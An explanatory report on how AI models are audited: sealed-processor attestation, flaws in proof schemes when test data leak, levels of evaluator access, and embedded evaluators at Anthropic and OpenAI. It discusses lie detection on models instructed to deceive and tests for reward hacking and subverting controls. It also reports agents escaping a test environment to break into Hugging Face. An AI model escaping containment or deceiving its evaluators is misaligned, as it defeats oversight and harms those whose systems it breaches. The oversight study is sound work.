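A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that runs a program in encrypted memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read the data. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it loaded. It signs with a key that nobody can extract.

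*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such an environment to test a model when the developer and the evaluator don't trust each other. The developer may first have the environment compress its model and attest that the small version comes from the large one. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted test program and data. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, program and data. Anyone can look this up in a public log. Later, a user can get an attestation with each answer showing that it came from the tested model.

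A dishonest evaluator could write a test program whose "result" contained the developer's secrets. For example, the program could hide the four numbers of the invented scorecard in the later decimal places of an approval rate. A developer should therefore insist on a result of pass or fail, or on a figure with two or three digits.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without protection. The price of 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without the sealed environment.)

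The model also had to be compressed to fit, which contributed to a fall in its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could test the compressed model and then deploy the full one. It would be unwise to certify the full model this way, because the two behave differently.

Newer graphics chips have their own sealed environments, and most of the slowdown has gone. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and about 3% on eight. Poorly chosen software settings can raise the loss to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026)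 also reports losses of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

Companies already offer services that run models in sealed environments. Microsoft's Azure does this with a language model and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Including the instructions is sensible, because changing them can alter a language model's decisions as much as changing its weights can.

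This speed requires trusting the company that made the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof rests on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers have studied for decades, whereas an attestation is worthless if somebody learns how to extract the chip's key or read its memory. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to protect against people with physical access to the machine, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that hardware makers have favoured speed even when that meant giving up resistance to physical attacks.

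The machine is therefore safer in a data centre that neither party controls, because a developer with the machine in its own building might tamper with it to get a false attestation, and an evaluator with the machine might extract the model. The parties could also repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that each can rely on the maker it trusts, but then a flaw in any one of the products could expose the model.

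Proving a test result for a scorecard takes so little computation that there is not much reason to accept these risks. The sealed environment is currently the only one of these methods that can run thousands of test queries on a large language model at a reasonable cost while keeping the model hidden.

### What the proofs assume about the test data

A proof that a model passed a test on one file of applicants does not show how the model will treat other people. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) argues that this gap undermines many of the published schemes. The proofs are mathematically sound, but they guarantee good behaviour in use only if the developer fixed the model without knowing the test data. Real audits often break this condition by using public data sets or reusing a file that developers have already seen.

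In one experiment, a model passed with more than 99% accuracy on the evaluator's data but got less than 30% right on fresh data of the same kind. The developer only needed to know part of the test file in advance. Proving that the developer trained the model correctly didn't help, because the developer still chose the training data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't reliably reveal the problem either.

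Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the six either suggest using public data or don't specify when the developer sees the test data. FairProof is one of the three that aren't vulnerable, because it checks each customer's own application instead of a test file.

Segal and colleagues recognized part of this danger in 2020. They preferred test data that the developer doesn't know, and proposed that a regulator with only public data alter it at random once the developer can no longer change the model. That works only if the alterations affect fair and unfair models differently, and they couldn't determine in advance how large the difference would be.

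As a remedy, Luck and colleagues recommend that the developer commit to its model before the evaluator draws fresh data at random from the population that matters. The developer then proves the result on that data. If t is the highest error rate that a scheme allows and d is a margin for chance, the evaluator passes any model whose measured error is at most t + d. A pass shows that the true error is almost certainly no more than t + 2d. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 test cases and a margin of 2 points keep the chance of a mistake in either direction below one in a thousand. If the scheme allows an error rate of 10%, the evaluator passes models with a measured error of up to 12%, and their true error is almost certainly no more than 14%. A margin of 1 point requires 40,000 cases for the same level of confidence.

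Fresh data are expensive, and the evaluator normally can't reuse a test file once the developer has seen it. The evaluator could keep the file secret from the developer by using secure computation, as Segal and colleagues do, but this makes the test slower. Alternatively, the developer could keep proving results on real customers' applications for as long as it uses the model.

A test of approval rates can use last week's applicants, but a test of accuracy needs older loans with known outcomes. These loans should come from other lenders, because the lender may have trained its scorecard on its own loans.

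Some claims have no test file to refresh. For example, a developer might want to prove that it trained a model by a method that protects the privacy of the people in the training data. The guarantee depends on the contents of those data, which the developer supplies. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could digitally sign their own record so that the developer couldn't invent or duplicate records, but they leave open how to do this efficiently.

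For ordinary fairness tests, commitments would make it safer for a regulator to share one file of applicants among all lenders. Every lender would publish a commitment to its scorecard by a set day, and the regulator would release the file only after that. A lender that changed its scorecard afterwards would have to wait for the next file or pay for one of its own.

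## How much access do outside evaluators of the largest AI models get?

A scorecard turns a few facts about an applicant into one decision, so a regulator and a lender can agree in advance on what to test. A large language model has no single decision to test, because it may write a refusal letter in one conversation and computer code in the next. Outsiders also have no file of typical uses to sample. Evaluators mostly want to know whether these models have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and whether they deceive users or evade their developers' controls.

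The developer also has more to lose. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Newer models probably cost far more. A thief who copied the weights would get the whole model, while a competitor who trains on its answers gets only part of its abilities. The thief could also remove the safeguards, which is why governments treat the theft of weights as a security risk.

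### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators of language models also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If the questions end up in a developer's training data, the next model may do well only because it has seen them before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Leaked questions about hacking could also be dangerous in themselves.

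A developer who knows the test method can cheat without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't need its model to detect a test, because the developer usually knows when an evaluator is testing and runs the model itself.

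Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let P be what each side wants to keep private and R what it needs to learn from the other. They call it a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer)

For example, the evaluator needs to know which version of the model it is testing, and the developer may not want to say. This is easy to resolve, because an arbitrary label can identify a version without describing it. It is harder to let the developer confirm that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, because the easiest way to check is to read the queries, which contain the secret questions.

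In 2025, most outside evaluators sent their queries through the developer's own interface and had to trust a promise that the queries would not be kept. The makers of the puzzle test ARC-AGI therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. Evaluators had little power to negotiate better terms, since a developer who disliked them could withdraw. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly written law could shift that power to evaluators and put the model's weights at risk.

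Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to secret tests. The first is that outsiders can't tell whether a secret test is any good. They reply that an official body could accredit the evaluators. The second is that developers know their models best and could help. After an early evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known the method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Losing that time is reasonable in a long evaluation but a serious drawback in a visit of a few days.

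A sealed processor can protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets, and Trask and colleagues used one to run private questions on a proprietary Google model. They know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret.

### From queries to weights

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access to a general model.

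| Level | What the evaluator can do | What this helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit text and read the replies | Harmful answers, and ways round the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as word probabilities or the activity of hidden layers | Hidden triggers, and signs of bias or invented facts |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the developer's machines without copying the weights | Which internal parts cause a behaviour, and whether further training weakens the safeguards |
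| White-box | Full access, including the weights | All of this, without depending on the developer's machines |

Even the first step beyond black-box access can save evaluators a lot of work. To estimate how often a model answers "yes" to a question to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an evaluator can ask it 738 times, a number given by Hoeffding's inequality. If the developer returns the probability of each possible next word, a single query gives the exact figure, at least for a one-word answer. But researchers have used these probabilities to work out part of a model's design, so developers are wary of releasing them.

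Evaluators need information from outside the model to answer some questions. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a programming language for technical diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, and only someone who can search that data can check. Evaluators also ask for a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain an attack may still contain the knowledge needed to carry it out.

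### What deeper access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an evaluator gains from seeing inside a model. For three tasks, they trained small neural networks to do the auditing and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the target model it could see.

In the first, the auditing network estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small classifiers. In the second, it had to detect when a developer answered one query with the model's response to another, using 1,500 classifiers. In the third, it had to spot lies told by four language models with public weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

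For the first task, the table shows the error of the estimated gap, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other two, it shows AUC, the chance that the auditing network rates a random false reply as more suspicious than a random honest one.

| Task | More queries | Seeing inside the model | Larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
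| Detecting substituted answers | helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | AUC rises by 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them | AUC rises by 0.13 with the layer nearest the output, then hardly at all | AUC rises by at most 0.035 |

The fairness result makes sense because a gap in average predictions depends only on a model's outputs. It supports Cen and Alur's view that black-box access is the minimum, and suggests that such access is often enough for testing fairness. An auditing network that received only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting substitutions, however many queries it had. A real evaluator could still catch some substitutions by using cases whose answers it already knew.

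Goyal and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can sometimes trade one resource for another, but the lie detector results show the limits of this. With 3,000 conversations and no view of the internals, the detectors' average AUC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 reached with only 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it was 0.98. Full access raised the AUC by 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, so a rule based on one model could require too much or too little access to another.

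The detectors' average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, and on one kind it was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Training on more conversations often made this worse, probably because the detectors learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An evaluator with deep access could therefore report excellent results on its own test and still miss other kinds of deception that matter.

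The study can help show which kinds of access are worth asking for, but its numbers shouldn't go into a rule. The classifiers had only five inputs, and the auditing networks learned from examples whose true answers the researchers knew, which an evaluator of a secret model wouldn't have.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

In late 2026, two developers let evaluators into their offices as well as giving them access to the model. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

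METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says it keeps some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

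Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom supervisors station inside banks. The team has similar access but less authority, because Anthropic can dismiss it, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works on site within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

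Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will mainly review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). This review is useful because OpenAI relies on those tests for every model.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can do this without revealing OpenAI's trade secrets, and readers can see which questions it couldn't pursue.

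| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, almost like the company's own risk team | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes its own findings |
| What the developer may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Stated grounds | Misuse and commercial sensitivity | Confidentiality |

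In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Access limited to an agreed scope, in pilots lasting a few weeks or months, is less than he promised.

METR now works inside two companies that compete directly, so each has to trust it with secrets that would be valuable to the other. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. METR reported two security incidents at its own organisation in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for querying public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

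### The price of a redaction

The first big test of these publication rights came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It didn't redact METR's main conclusions, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss,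 but found some of the omissions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

Readers therefore know the conclusion and roughly where the evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning and have to rely on METR's judgement. This matters more than usual here because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might look at the same data and conclude that the speed-up was smaller, or that AI had less to do with it.

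The House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a copy by 11 December. He accepted that commercial secrets might justify not publishing material, but not withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential.

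Byrne's distinction is sound. Florida's commission can discuss a hurricane model's secrets in a closed meeting before it votes, and the EU's AI Act gives authorities access to some confidential material. Readers should be chosen carefully, because a parliamentary committee may not be the best body to judge data on AI research and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. But these concerns don't explain why no public body should see the evidence.

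Redaction hasn't stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. Anthropic's August risk report judged the danger from automated AI research to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, and an evaluator who had only queried the models could hardly have reached that conclusion.

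### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, may bring outside evaluation to more developers. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI presents its four pilots as one way it is keeping that pledge.

On that wording, a company can keep the pledge by using an evaluator instead of an auditor. METR was once careful to distinguish the two. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, said that METR did not mean to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

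### Access by consent

Supporters can point out that outsiders had much less access before. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Six people with four months, or with continuing access to internal systems, can do far more.

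Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons to examine more than the final version. A model may do serious harm inside the company before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute.

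*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. The complaint about staff numbers may become less important, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

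More money won't stop developers from revoking evaluators' access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, and nothing stopped it from doing so (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Anthropic opened its offices to METR the following month, but it could turn METR away too.

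Employee-like access is probably the best source of evidence that outsiders have yet had about these companies, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that it can produce unwelcome findings. But it isn't certification. A certifier decides whether a named version meets published requirements, while METR's reports assess risks without a pass mark that anyone else has set. If METR's findings were bad, Anthropic could still release the model.

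Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something closer to a certificate, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the result. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitoring covers every AI agent in the company, an evaluator could look for an agent that it misses. The claim would be public, and the verdict could be published without revealing how the monitoring works. But the developer would still choose which claims to make.
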